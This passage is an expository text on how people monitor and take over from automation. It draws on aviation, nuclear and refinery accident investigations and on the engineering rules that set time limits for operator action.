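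Casner and colleagues, however, had no earlier scores for the same pilots and no comparison group that had flown without automation. Pilots might have made some of the same errors 20 years earlier, and the airspeed fault left the pilots in the study with no correct reading to use. A 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer gives better evidence that thinking skills fade faster than hand-eye skills. The researchers trained pilots to a set standard, then stopped them flying for four months. The pilots' hand-eye skills survived well, but their memory for procedures and ability to keep track of the flight deteriorated significantly. Unlike the pilots in that experiment, airline pilots keep flying and can follow what the automation is doing.

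### Where pilots' thoughts go

Whether they take that chance depends partly on what they think about. Casner and Schooler (2014), in *Thoughts in Flight*, had 18 airline pilots fly a simulated descent into New York and choose how much of it to automate. Every two minutes, an experimenter asked whether they were thinking about the immediate task, the flight more broadly or something else, such as dinner.

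With more automation, pilots' thoughts about the immediate task fell from 50 to 27 percent, and broader thoughts about the flight rose from 29 to 56 percent. Designers hope for this shift when they free pilots from routine work. Unrelated thoughts hardly changed, at 21 percent with less automation and 18 percent with more. They depended more on whether pilots were meeting their altitude and speed targets, at 21 percent when they were and 7 percent when they were not.

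The comparison between levels of automation is uncertain because only 24 of the 144 answers came from pilots using the lower level. Pilots also chose the level themselves, and may have chosen less automation when they expected changes to their instructions. The autopilot was steering at both levels. Casner and colleagues found a clearer difference when they compared automatic with manual flight in their test of flying skills. Unrelated thoughts made up 20 percent of answers with the autopilot, 12 percent when pilots followed the display's instructions by hand, and 7 percent when they flew by the basic instruments.

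Some of this drifting may be harmless, since pilots whose thoughts wandered more were no worse at holding their course, altitude and speed. But they made more errors when navigating without the computer (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings when the airspeed readings were false (0.76). Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots who habitually stop following the automation gradually lose the skills it replaces. Pilots with weaker navigation skills might also find the flight harder to follow and so think about something else, which could produce the same correlations.

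The two explanations lead to different training. If drifting attention causes the loss of skill, airlines could teach pilots to follow the automation more actively by working out each step before the computer takes it. If weak skills come first, pilots would need more practice at navigating and diagnosing faults, which Casner and colleagues also recommend. They were unsure whether training could improve monitoring, because people find it hard to keep their minds on a machine that seldom fails.

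## What accident investigations show about late correction

Accident investigators study cases in which real harm occurred, whereas a late correction in a simulator hurts nobody and most experiments end soon after the failure. Using recorders, logs and interviews, investigators can often work out when each step between a fault and its correction happened, sometimes to the second. The table outlines four well-documented accidents. Times are measured from the start of the fault unless stated otherwise.

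| Accident | Fault | First available sign | Human recognition | Effective action | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Airlines 006 (1985) | An engine fails to speed up | Engine gauges, almost at once | Engine trouble soon; the severe roll after about 3 min 40 s | Stable flight after about 6 min | Badly damaged tail, two serious injuries |
| Air France 447 (2009) | Ice blocks the airspeed probes | Autopilot disconnects, almost at once | Lost airspeed after 11 s; the stall never | None | 228 deaths after 4 min 23 s |
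| Three Mile Island (1979) | A relief valve sticks open | Falling pressure, within minutes | After more than 2 h | Backup valve closed after 2 h 22 min | Severe damage to the reactor core |
| Milford Haven (1994) | A valve stays shut during a plant upset | Liquid building up in a column | Not in time | None | Explosion about 5 h after the upset began, 26 injured |

For at least a while in all four accidents, the people in charge could have prevented or limited the harm. On the China Airlines flight, automation hid a growing problem. The Air France pilots had to take over without warning, the reactor operators relied on a misleading light, and the refinery operators had more alarms than they could read.

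### An autopilot that hid the problem

On 19 February 1985, China Airlines flight 006, a Boeing 747 with 274 people on board, was cruising at 41,000 feet on its way to Los Angeles. The autopilot was steering, and another automatic system was controlling the thrust. At 10:11:10 that system commanded more thrust. Three engines responded fully, but the outermost engine on the right wing did not. The flight engineer saw this on the gauges and tried to restore its thrust, but the engine stopped at 10:12:42.

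With less thrust on the right, the aircraft tended to turn and roll to the right. Pilots normally counter this with the rudder, but the autopilot could use only the control surfaces on the wings, so it turned the control wheel further and further to the left. The flight recorder readings below come from the US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986).

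| Time | Control wheel turned left | Bank of the wings |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° | 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | 20° | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9°, the autopilot's limit | 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | 22.9° | Level |
| 10:14:33 | 22° | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° | 64° right |

For almost three minutes, the attitude indicator, which shows the aircraft's tilt, looked close to normal, and the heading changed by only about 4 degrees. Then the autopilot reached its limit, and the aircraft began rolling to the right.

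The captain was concentrating on his falling airspeed. At 10:14:50 he disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster, but he had not used the rudder to correct the imbalance. The aircraft rolled onto its back and fell more than 10,000 feet in 33 seconds. In cloud, he could not tell which way up the aircraft was. He regained control only after it came out of the cloud at about 11,000 feet, by which time the forces on it had torn off parts of the tail.

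Like the stuck cooling valve in the earlier example, this fault was hidden at first. The roll did not show on the attitude indicator for 2 minutes 48 seconds, then showed for 52 seconds but went largely unheeded. Recovery took almost two and a half minutes more.

More frequent checks would have helped during those 52 seconds. The attitude indicator was beside the airspeed indicator that the captain was watching, and a glance every ten seconds would have given him about five chances to see the roll. The first few would have mattered most because the roll was accelerating, from an average of 0.7 degrees a second over the first 35 seconds to 2.4 over the next 17.

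Before that, checking the attitude indicator more often would have revealed little. The best sign of trouble was the control wheel, which the captain did not regularly check. An alert that the autopilot was nearing its limit would have been more useful than a shorter checking interval, and it would have met Bainbridge's demand that automation fail obviously.

The NTSB thinks the captain would probably have noticed the imbalance if he had been flying by hand, because he would have had to hold the wheel turned to one side. His training manual told pilots to correct for a failed engine with the rudder, disconnect the autopilot while they adjusted the correction, and then reconnect it.

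### A handover without warning

On 1 June 2009, Air France 447 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, with two copilots in charge while the captain rested. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and at 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected. According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French air accident investigation authority, the copilot's probe had started to freeze no more than a second and a half earlier. Checking the instruments more often therefore could not have given the crew useful warning.

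The pilots noticed the disconnection at once. One took the controls, and the other said "we've lost the speeds" 11 seconds after the disconnection. But the pilot flying raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed and slowed. His colleague saw the climb and asked him several times to descend. He lowered the nose a little, but the aircraft kept climbing.

A continuous stall warning began at 2:10:51. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The pilot flying instead raised the nose again. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and then fell at roughly 10,000 feet a minute. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the disconnection, but none of the three recognised the stall, and the aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28.

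The stall warning became misleading. It stopped after 54 seconds because the aircraft was in such an extreme state that its computers rejected the sensor readings. The pilot later lowered the nose, which was the right action, but this made the readings valid again and restarted the warning, so it seemed to bring the problem back.

The display also sometimes showed guidance bars, which indicate how to move the controls. For much of the minute after the disconnection, the bars were in a mode that indicated a climb. The crew had not switched them off, so they may have made raising the nose seem reasonable.

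The aircraft could still have been recovered in the first 46 seconds, before the continuous stall warning. A BEA simulation found that if the pilot had not touched the stick, the aircraft would gradually have rolled, but its pitch and altitude would have changed little. The handover was dangerous because the pilot made large corrections before either copilot understood the situation. Both had practised in a simulator for unreliable airspeed within the previous six months, so that training evidently did not prepare them well enough.

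Both pilots were already watching the instruments, so more frequent checks would have done little to help them recognise the stall, though they might have helped a little with the climb. The BEA counts the second pilot's late identification of the change in flight path among the causes, and he might have objected sooner if he had looked at the nose angle earlier. But he did object well before the stall, and the other pilot's correction was too weak. Similarly, in simulator tests, almost all the Boeing 747 pilots noticed an instrument fault, but many handled it badly.

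### A light that showed the command

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the main supply of water to the steam generators failed at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, and a relief valve opened to reduce it. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open.

A light on the control panel indicated that the control system had cut the power that opened the valve. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but the light did not show the valve's actual position. Cooling water escaped for 2 hours and 22 minutes, until someone closed a backup valve in the same pipe. The President's Commission that investigated the accident estimated that about 32,000 gallons, over a third of the cooling system's capacity, escaped in the first 100 minutes. At that average rate, closing the backup valve after 20 minutes would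 have limited the leak to about 6,400 gallons.

Water leaked out steadily, and the fuel could withstand losing a good deal of it as long as the rest still covered and cooled the core. Once the top of the core was exposed, the fuel overheated quickly. Closing the backup valve stopped the leak, but by then the core was suffering severe damage, and the operators did not restore steady cooling until that evening.

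A second reading also misled them. The operators judged how much water was in the cooling system by the level in the pressurizer, a tank that keeps the system under pressure. With the relief valve at the top of the tank open, the level rose even while the system was losing water. The operators thought the system was getting too full, so they cut back the flow from the emergency pumps that were refilling it.

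The temperature of the pipe leading from the relief valve was a better clue. The plant's procedures required operators to close the backup valve if that temperature exceeded 130°F. But the President's Commission found that the backup valve had stayed open even though the pipe had been well above this limit before the accident. Because the pipe was already hot, its temperature was no longer a clear sign of a new leak. Other warnings had also become less informative. A shift supervisor testified that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit.

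Checking the panel light more often would have made no difference, because every check would have missed the same thing. The operators needed to compare the light with other evidence, or have someone new look at the problem. One operator later testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested closing the backup valve.

Routine checks could have caught another fault, however. Two closed valves were blocking the emergency water supply to the steam generators. Fourteen seconds into the accident, an operator saw that the emergency pumps were running but missed two lights showing that the valves were closed. A maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why he missed the other. The President's Commission found that operators did not systematically check valve positions when shifts changed. Doing so might have revealed the closed valves before the emergency, when operators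 had time to look. They opened the valves after eight minutes, so this delay did far less harm than the one with the relief valve, though it added to the confusion.

### Too many alarms to read

On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. The operators had hours to respond, and they spent the rest of the morning trying to steady the plant. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, lists among the causes a control valve that was shut when the control system showed it as open.

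Because of that valve, liquid could enter a distillation column but not leave it. The liquid overflowed into the flare system, which is meant to burn off waste gas, and broke a corroded pipe. About 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped and exploded at 1:23 p.m.

In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators received 275 alarms, one every 2.4 seconds. If each alarm took ten seconds to read and assess, they had 46 minutes of work and 22 minutes between them to do it. In terms of Senders's model, the alarms required more than twice the attention available. Extra checks would have left even less time for each alarm. Industry guidance has since set limits on alarm rates.

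Earlier that morning, operators could have exposed the fault by comparing the flow into the column with the flow out of it, but not by rereading the valve's indicator. The displays made the comparison difficult because, as the Health and Safety Executive notes, they did not give operators the overview of the process they needed.

The operators could also have made the plant safe without finding the fault. The Health and Safety Executive criticises attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. A rule requiring a shutdown if nobody could explain the disturbance within, say, an hour would have limited the harm without better detection. But it would have led to some unnecessary shutdowns, which are costly and carry their own risks. The best time limit therefore depends on how often operators can solve such problems safely while the plant keeps running.

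### Knowing how it ended

Investigators and their readers know the outcome, which affects how they judge the people involved. In experiments in the 1970s, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who knew how an event turned out rated that outcome as more predictable than people who didn't know it. The turned control wheel and the hot pipe seem like obvious clues now because investigators have singled them out from many other readings. At the time, the captain was also dealing with a failed engine and falling airspeed, and the reactor operators were dealing with dozens of alarms.

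Investigators also know more precisely what the machines did than what the people noticed. The NTSB could match the flight recorder's data to clock time within a second. But the China Airlines aircraft's voice recorder kept only the last 30 minutes and ran until after the landing, so it recorded over the conversation during the accident.

Investigators therefore had to rely heavily on the crew's memory of what they had noticed, which was partly wrong. The flight engineer believed that all four engines had failed, but the evidence showed that three had kept running. The pilots thought their attitude indicators had broken, but the NTSB concluded that the pilots had most likely become disoriented. Knowing when a crew recognized the problem is crucial to understanding late correction, but that moment is often the least certain point on the timeline.

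Even an accurate timeline can support different explanations. The China Airlines accident happened at 2:14 a.m. Taipei time, four or five hours after the captain's usual bedtime. The NTSB accepted that fatigue and boredom could have impaired him, but it blamed distraction and over-reliance on the autopilot, partly because he had been alert to the situation as it developed. That alertness does not clearly rule out fatigue, because a tired pilot could also notice his falling airspeed and then fail to look at anything else.

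To explain why people make poor monitors, the investigators also cited Young's laboratory experiment and work by Kessel and Wickens on controlling versus watching. Their view that the captain would have noticed the imbalance if he had been flying by hand is plausible, but it does not independently confirm those experiments.

### The missing count of rescues

Investigators need to study safe flights as well as accidents, because accidents alone cannot show how often people in the same situation succeed. Suppose that in eight out of ten accidents following an engine failure, the crew had left the autopilot on. If eight out of ten crews who handled the same failure safely had also left it on, the autopilot probably made little difference. If only two out of ten had, there would be good reason to suspect that leaving it on contributed to the accidents.

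Accident investigations sometimes find earlier flights on which crews handled the same failure. The engine that failed on China Airlines 006 had also lost thrust at high altitude four days earlier and again one day earlier. Both times, the crew restarted it at 30,000 feet or lower and continued the flight. On flight 006, the captain ordered a restart at 41,000 feet, well above the 30,000-foot limit for a reliable restart. The NTSB cites the earlier flights as evidence that a crew had enough time to deal with the failure. But the logbook entries it quotes do not mention how the earlier crews used the autopilot, so they can't be used to test the NTSB's explanation for the accident.

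Three Mile Island also had a precedent. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. According to the President's Commission, the operators there also misread the rising water level and interfered with the emergency water supply. But someone closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes, and there were no serious consequences. The reactor was running at only 9 percent of full power, so its fuel was producing much less heat and the operators had more time. Their success therefore does not show that they were better at finding the fault than the Three Mile Island crew. The incident was a useful warning, but the Commission found that the manufacturer and the nuclear regulator had disregarded several warnings that operators needed clearer instructions for such events.

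For comparison with Air France 447, the BEA studied 13 other cases in which Airbus A330s or A340s had unreliable airspeed readings while cruising. All 13 aircraft stayed within their safe flight limits. Apart from deliberate descents, their altitude generally varied by no more than about 1,000 feet. Yet four crews did not identify the problem as unreliable airspeed, and neither the flight data nor the crews' accounts showed that any crew had carried out the memorised steps of the official procedure.

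Failing to use the procedure therefore does not explain why only Air France 447 crashed. Pilots on the other flights generally held a steady cruising attitude or descended. Nine of the 13 flights had stall warnings, and some crews responded by descending.

In 2003, both pilots of another A330 raised the nose after their autopilot disconnected, one pulling the stick all the way back. They set off the stall warning several times, but pushed the nose down strongly each time, and their altitude varied by less than 600 feet over the four-minute episode. These cases suggest that a steady attitude and the right response to a stall warning mattered more than identifying the original fault.

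The BEA also compared crews' statements from 17 similar events. Many of these crews, who landed safely, had found the stall warning surprising and inconsistent with the situation. Similar doubt may help explain why the Air France pilots did not act on it.

Thirteen safe flights are too few to show that the danger was small. If one in five such events ended in an accident, the chance of 13 safe outcomes in a row would still be about 1 in 18. The sample may also be unrepresentative. The BEA left the 2003 flight out of the 13 because it had no report from the crew, and it may never have heard of other events.

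### Several causes at once

Sorting accidents by mechanism helps to identify remedies, but each of these accidents involved more than one. Air France 447 began with a sudden handover, and then its stall warning gave misleading feedback. Operators at both Milford Haven and Three Mile Island had a false valve reading and too many alarms. Choosing one main mechanism for each accident is a judgement about what most delayed the correction.

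The damage at Three Mile Island would have been minor if the relief valve had closed, if the operators had realised that it was stuck, or if they had left the emergency pumps running. Since any one of these would have been enough, nobody can meaningfully say what percentage of the damage was due to the misleading light. Crediting each remedy with preventing the whole accident would count the same benefit three times.

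Removing one cause does not always prevent an accident. At Milford Haven, the Health and Safety Executive also found poor maintenance and a plant modification whose possible consequences nobody had assessed. With fewer alarms, the operators would have had a better chance of finding the shut valve, but they might still have trusted its indicator and kept the unit running.

### Corrections on ordinary flights

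Researchers have to study flights that end normally to learn how often crews correct automation successfully. The Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), a joint group of US regulators and industry, did so in a report to the Federal Aviation Administration on how pilots use automated flight systems. The group used data from normal operations as well as accidents, incidents and interviews (National Business Aviation Association, 2014). Trained observers collected some of the normal-operations data by sitting in the cockpit and recording problems, errors and the crew's responses.

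The Flight Deck Automation Working Group found that pilots often manage safety and operational risks, including equipment malfunctions, and that the aviation system relies on them to do so. It also found that pilots sometimes depend too much on automated systems and may be reluctant to step in. The NTSB described the same reluctance in 1986. It cited two landings in which crews kept using an automatic throttle that held the aircraft well above the intended speed. Both aircraft ran off the end of the runway.

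To turn "frequently" into a success rate, observers would also have to count the times when a crew should have corrected the automation but did not, including those that caused no harm. Observers in the cockpit can miss some of these, because a pilot who silently notices a problem may look the same as one who never notices it. Crews may also be more careful when someone is watching.

Even so, successes could far outnumber accidents. Suppose crews need to correct the automation on one flight in five, and failing to do so causes an accident on one flight in ten million. For each accident, there would be about two million flights on which the crew either corrected the automation or failed to but had no accident. Anyone who studied only the accidents would greatly underestimate how well the arrangement usually works.

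But most of those two million occasions would be easy, such as noticing a wrongly entered altitude with several minutes to spare. An excellent record on such problems would be weak evidence of how a crew would handle a sudden loss of airspeed readings at night. The 13 airspeed events are better evidence, though there are few of them, because those crews faced much the same problem as the pilots of Air France 447.

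## Time limits for human action in engineering rules

Engineers have to decide in advance which faults to leave to people and which a machine must handle alone. They compare the time available, which is how long operators have before harm becomes unavoidable, with the time required, which is how long operators need to notice the fault, diagnose it and act. Nuclear regulators typically allow operators half an hour, process engineers calculate a limit for each hazard, and aircraft certification has assumed a few seconds.

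### Half an hour without operators

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects safety systems to start automatically if a fault needs a response within about 30 minutes, and to keep the plant safe for about that long without human help. The reason, according to its guide for inspectors, *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), is that operators are most likely to make mistakes just after a fault appears, when they are under stress, face many alarms and do not yet understand the situation. Designers can give them more time by installing larger equipment, such as a cooling tank that lasts half an hour without operator action.

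During the half hour, the rule also lets operators start a safety system early or try to restore one that has failed, but they should not be able to switch off one that is responding correctly. This restriction guards against mistakes like the one at Three Mile Island, where operators cut back the emergency pumps.

Regulators disagree about when the half hour begins. The Western European regulators' association counts from the event that starts the problem, while ONR counts from when the operators receive a signal. If instruments take ten minutes to reveal a slow leak, the plant must cope without operator action for 30 minutes under the European rule and 40 under ONR's. In comments that the NRC published, a reviewer of a 2008 paper on manual actions also asked "Less than 30 minutes from what?" beside a 30-minute limit.

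ONR applies the rule to the accidents that a plant's design must withstand. When analysts assess the plant's overall risk, or study severe accidents beyond the design, they use best estimates of how quickly operators would respond. ONR also accepts shorter times for simple jobs. For example, a crane driver who hears an alarm is already at the controls, has few possible faults to consider, and can make the load safe by stopping the crane.

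The 30-minute figure is a convention that forces designers to rely less on quick human action. ONR acknowledges that it does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need, which would give a different answer for every event and plant.

### A time budget

ONR's guide divides the operators' response into stages, which a designer can turn into a time budget. Suppose a reactor's cooling pump fails and the operators, working from the control room, have to connect a reserve supply.

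| Event | Minute |
|---|---|
| The plant needs the reserve supply | 0 |
| An alarm informs the operators | 1 |
| The operators are ready to act, according to task analysis | 13 |
| The designer may start counting on their action | 31 |
| The operators finish the six-minute task | 37 |
| Last moment at which the reserve supply can prevent damage | 45 |

The design passes with eight minutes to spare. If the last safe moment were minute 35, the design would fail, even though the analysis suggests that operators could finish by minute 19. The designer would then have to automate the connection or change the plant so that it could last longer without it.

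The design also fails if someone has to open the valves out in the plant. ONR still allows 30 minutes for diagnosis in the control room, then adds time for communication, travel and the task. If passing on the instruction takes three minutes, the walk eight and the task seven, the work ends at minute 48. The International Atomic Energy Agency suggests allowing 60 minutes for actions outside the control room, but ONR warns that even this may not be enough.

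A budget should also show what happens if an estimate is wrong. In the original example, a crew that needed 35 minutes for diagnosis would finish at minute 42, still in time, but one that needed 40 would finish at minute 47, too late. ONR recommends looking for these "cliff edge" effects, where a small extra delay turns a success into a failure.

### American rules for manual action

The American Nuclear Society first published ANSI/ANS-58.8, its standard on operator response times, in 1984 as *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions*. That version helped designers decide whether operators could start a safety system or whether the plant needed automatic protection. A conference paper, *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*, describes the standard's timing requirements as simple rules for preliminary design, with conservative margins.

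The 1994 edition, *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions*, used separately calculated intervals for diagnosis and action, with an exception for the use of performance data. The current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), which the society reaffirmed in 2024, also covers how to validate and track the times. This matters because a time that was realistic when the plant opened may no longer be realistic after changes to its equipment, procedures or staffing.

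*Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (Kolaczkowski, 2007), also known as NUREG-1852, describes two NRC tests for operator actions during a fire. An action is feasible if a crew can complete it in the time available. To be reliable, it also needs a time margin to cover what a demonstration cannot reproduce, such as smoke, an unusual fire or a slower crew.

Suppose a crew takes 14 minutes to complete an action in a demonstration, and the action must be finished within 20 minutes. The action is feasible, with a margin of six minutes, or 43 percent of the time required. If smoke and a slower crew could together add eight minutes, the margin is too small and the action is not reliable. This conclusion depends on an estimate of the delay, because engineers can't fill a working plant with smoke to measure it.

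The method came out of a dispute about whether human action should replace physical protection at all. In *Fire Protection Program* (2005), the NRC proposed letting plants operating before 1979 use manual actions as another way to shut down safely after a fire. NIRS, an anti-nuclear campaign group, called the proposal a "Trojan Horse" because plants could use it to make up for fire barriers and other equipment that did not meet the rules. The NRC withdrew the proposed rule in 2006. A time margin cannot resolve this objection, since a barrier works whether or not anyone notices the fire.

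### How failure becomes less likely with time

Risk analysts need the probability that a crew will fail, not just a pass-or-fail result. They often separate diagnosis from action and use a time-reliability curve for the diagnosis, which gives the probability that a crew still has not worked out what to do after a certain time.

Suppose half of crews diagnose a fault within eight minutes and one in 20 needs more than 20 minutes. The middle column below shows how the probability of failure falls over time if diagnosis times follow a lognormal distribution. The last column also assumes that one crew in 100 settles on a wrong explanation and never gives it up.

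| Time available for diagnosis | Failures if only speed matters | Failures if 1 crew in 100 stays wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 34% | 35% |
| 20 minutes | 5% | 6% |
| 30 minutes | 0.9% | 1.9% |
| 60 minutes | 0.015% | 1.0% |

Extending the time from 30 minutes to an hour makes failure about 60 times less likely if crews fail only because they are too slow, but it cuts the risk by less than half if some crews continue to misunderstand the problem. At Three Mile Island, operators misread the plant's condition for more than two hours because of a misleading panel light. ONR warns inspectors that time may not be the main influence on how operators perform, because displays, procedures and training matter too.

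Analysts have based some curves on simulator exercises, grouping similar actions, but other curves depend heavily on expert judgement. Simulators cannot provide enough data to check the lowest probabilities. If 20 crews all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. About 300 crews would all have to succeed to show that the rate was below 1 percent. A figure such as 0.015 percent therefore comes mainly from the assumed shape of the curve.

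### Process safety time

In refineries and chemical plants, engineers work out a separate time limit for each hazard. The process safety time is the time from a fault to the harmful event it would cause without intervention. Operators have only part of this time to act, because the alarm sounds some time after the fault and the process takes time to respond to a correction.

In the earlier example, a cooling-water valve stuck half shut at 2:00 a.m. If the reactor's relief valve would open at 2:45, the process safety time is 45 minutes. Suppose a high-temperature alarm sounds at 2:14. The process needs eight minutes to respond, so the operator has to act by 2:37, 23 minutes after the alarm. Diagnosis, decision and action took 12 minutes in the example, leaving 11 to spare. If the relief valve would open at 2:30 instead, the operator would have only eight minutes for 12 minutes of work, so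 the plant would need an automatic shutdown.

When engineers estimate how often an accident will happen, they can count an operator's response to an alarm as a protective layer, a barrier that works independently of the others. They can do this only if the alarm calls for a specific action, a trained operator is on duty with enough time to take it, and the alarm does not depend on the equipment whose failure caused the problem. Even then, they usually assume that the response fails at least one time in ten.

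Accidents are much rarer when the alarm is independent of the fault. If a fault occurs once every ten years and the operator stops nine out of ten from causing an accident, there will be one accident a century. But if a fifth of the faults begin in a temperature sensor that also triggers the alarm, the alarm stays silent in those cases, and an accident happens about once every 36 years.

The one-in-ten figure is a cautious convention, and no single figure could be right for every alarm. An operator may do much better with one clear alarm and plenty of time, or much worse during a plant upset.

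### More alarms than one operator can answer

How quickly operators can respond to an alarm also depends on how many other alarms they have to handle. The two main industry guides on this are EEMUA 191, from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, and the American standard ISA-18.2. The fourth edition of EEMUA 191 is *Alarm Systems* (2024). ISA-18.2 dates from 2009 and has a 2016 edition.

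ABB, which makes control systems, lists EEMUA 191's targets as less than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. Emerson, another manufacturer, gives a looser average of one or two every ten minutes and recommends action when the rate exceeds three. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, defines an alarm flood as a rate higher than the operator can manage, for example more than ten alarms in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

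Suppose that after an upset, one alarm arrives every minute and each takes the operator two minutes to read, check and deal with. If the operator answers them in order, each alarm waits a minute longer than the one before, so the thirteenth waits 12 minutes. If the thirteenth is the high-temperature alarm from the cooling example, the 11 spare minutes run out before the operator looks at it, and the relief valve opens.

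Ten alarms in ten minutes is not quite a flood by IChemE's example, but it is twice what an operator who needs two minutes per alarm can handle. At 30 seconds per alarm, the same operator could keep up easily. The alarm limits are therefore useful for finding badly overloaded control rooms, but meeting them does not mean that an operator can cope with a particular upset. To determine that, a plant would have to measure how long its operators take to handle each alarm.

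Ranking alarms by priority can help. ABB gives EEMUA's target as 5 percent of alarms at high priority, 15 percent at medium and the rest at low. If the operator answers high-priority alarms first and the temperature alarm is the only high-priority one waiting, it waits no more than two minutes. But designers have to predict which alarms will be urgent, and the same alarm may matter much more in one upset than in another.

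According to the Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016), meeting EEMUA's recommendations may mean cutting alarms by an order of magnitude. Plants struggle to do this without making operators less aware of what is happening. An alarm that needs no immediate action may still help an operator diagnose a later fault, so a plant that removes the alarm needs to show that information another way.

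### A few seconds in the cockpit

Some autopilot failures become dangerous within seconds. Test pilots check that pilots can recover from them by introducing a failure and waiting a set time before correcting it. The FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014) divides this wait into recognition and reaction. The test should normally allow at least one second for recognising a sudden failure, and the reaction time depends on how closely the pilot is likely to be watching.

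| Phase of flight | Recognition | Reaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb, cruise, descent and holding | At least 1 s | 3 s | At least 4 s |
| Manoeuvring, such as turns | At least 1 s | 1 s | At least 2 s |
| Approach | At least 1 s | 1 s | At least 2 s |
| Last part of the landing, below about 80 feet | At least 1 s | None | At least 1 s |

These delays largely determine how severe a failure looks in a test. If a failed autopilot rolls an aircraft at 6 degrees a second, the bank reaches 24 degrees after four seconds and 60 degrees after ten. A pilot who can easily recover from a 24-degree bank may have serious trouble at 60 degrees.

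The reaction times go back at least to the FAA's *Automatic Pilot Systems Approval* (1965). It notes that earlier approval programmes had accepted a three-second delay for airliners, but cites no experiments. It justifies the delays partly on the grounds that operating procedures required at least one pilot to monitor the autopilot at all times. But requiring pilots to monitor the autopilot does not ensure that they pay attention, and laboratory experiments have since shown that people can be very poor at monitoring reliable automation.

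Slow failures have no standard recognition time. The 2014 guidance accepts that during cruise, a slow roll may go unnoticed for a significant time unless the aircraft has an alert for excessive bank. It also says that control wheel movement alone should not count as a sufficient sign of a sudden failure. The captain of China Airlines 006 missed that kind of movement. The guidance now recommends considering an alert for when the autopilot may be hiding unequal engine thrust.

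Other crews have also missed slow rolls. FAA (2022) describes a 1991 incident in which an airliner was cruising at 31,000 feet when failure lights for the navigation system came on. The crew discovered that the aircraft was banking steeply only when they cross-checked their instruments. It lost nearly 10,000 feet before they recovered. Investigators found that an autopilot failure could cause this kind of slow roll. A four-second allowance helps little in such cases, because it starts only when the pilot has something to recognise.

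### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push its nose up. Boeing added a control function called MCAS to counter this. If a sensor showed that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the stabilizer, the horizontal surface at the tail, to push the nose down. It operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. But if the sensor still showed too steep an angle five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS moved the stabilizer again.

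In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the NTSB examined how Boeing assessed the danger of MCAS acting when it should not. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement, immediately counter it with the normal controls, and follow a memorised procedure if it continued. Boeing therefore rated the hazard "major", two grades below "catastrophic".

The assumed response time was probably about four seconds. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) observed that manufacturers seemed to add the one-second recognition time and the three-second reaction time from the test guidance, and then design aircraft assuming that pilots would respond correctly within those four seconds. The report is by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and foreign aviation authorities.

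Boeing tested the hazard with pilots in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would have. It did not simulate a faulty sensor, so the pilots experienced none of the other warnings that such a fault would cause.

On 29 October 2018, one of Lion Air 610's sensors was reading about 20 degrees too high. As the aircraft took off from Jakarta, the captain's control column began shaking to warn of a stall, and the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The pilots corrected this, and about five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again. They extended the flaps for almost two minutes and then retracted them. Over the next six minutes, MCAS activated more than 20 times, or at least once every 18 seconds on average. The crew countered each movement, but only partly for the last few. All 189 people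 on board died.

The same fault had occurred on the aircraft's previous flight, with a different crew. After the stabilizer had moved several times, that captain used two cutout switches to disconnect its motor. When he reconnected it, the problem returned, so he disconnected it again and left it off. The crew finished the flight by adjusting the stabilizer by hand. The failure was therefore survivable, but the crew did not recognise it immediately.

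On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines 302 had a similar sensor fault. MCAS first pushed the nose down for nine seconds. The captain began to correct this with the trim switches about 12 seconds after the movement started, three seconds after it ended. After a second movement, the crew discussed the cutout switches and evidently used them. But the aircraft was still out of balance, and they had to keep pulling back to stay level. About half a minute before impact, the trim motor appears to have been reconnected. MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and all 157 people on board died.

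Both crews responded to the first movement, but neither immediately followed the procedure for a runaway stabilizer. Boeing had expected pilots to recognise a continuous movement as a runaway, but MCAS kept stopping and starting. The crews also had several other warnings to interpret. As in experiments on taking over from automation, responding within seconds did not mean people had understood the fault.

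The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts would affect pilots' responses. It recommended that manufacturers reassess the 737 MAX and other airliners, taking into account all the likely alerts. It also asked the FAA to develop better ways to test assumptions about pilots, and to require displays that show crews which action is most urgent.

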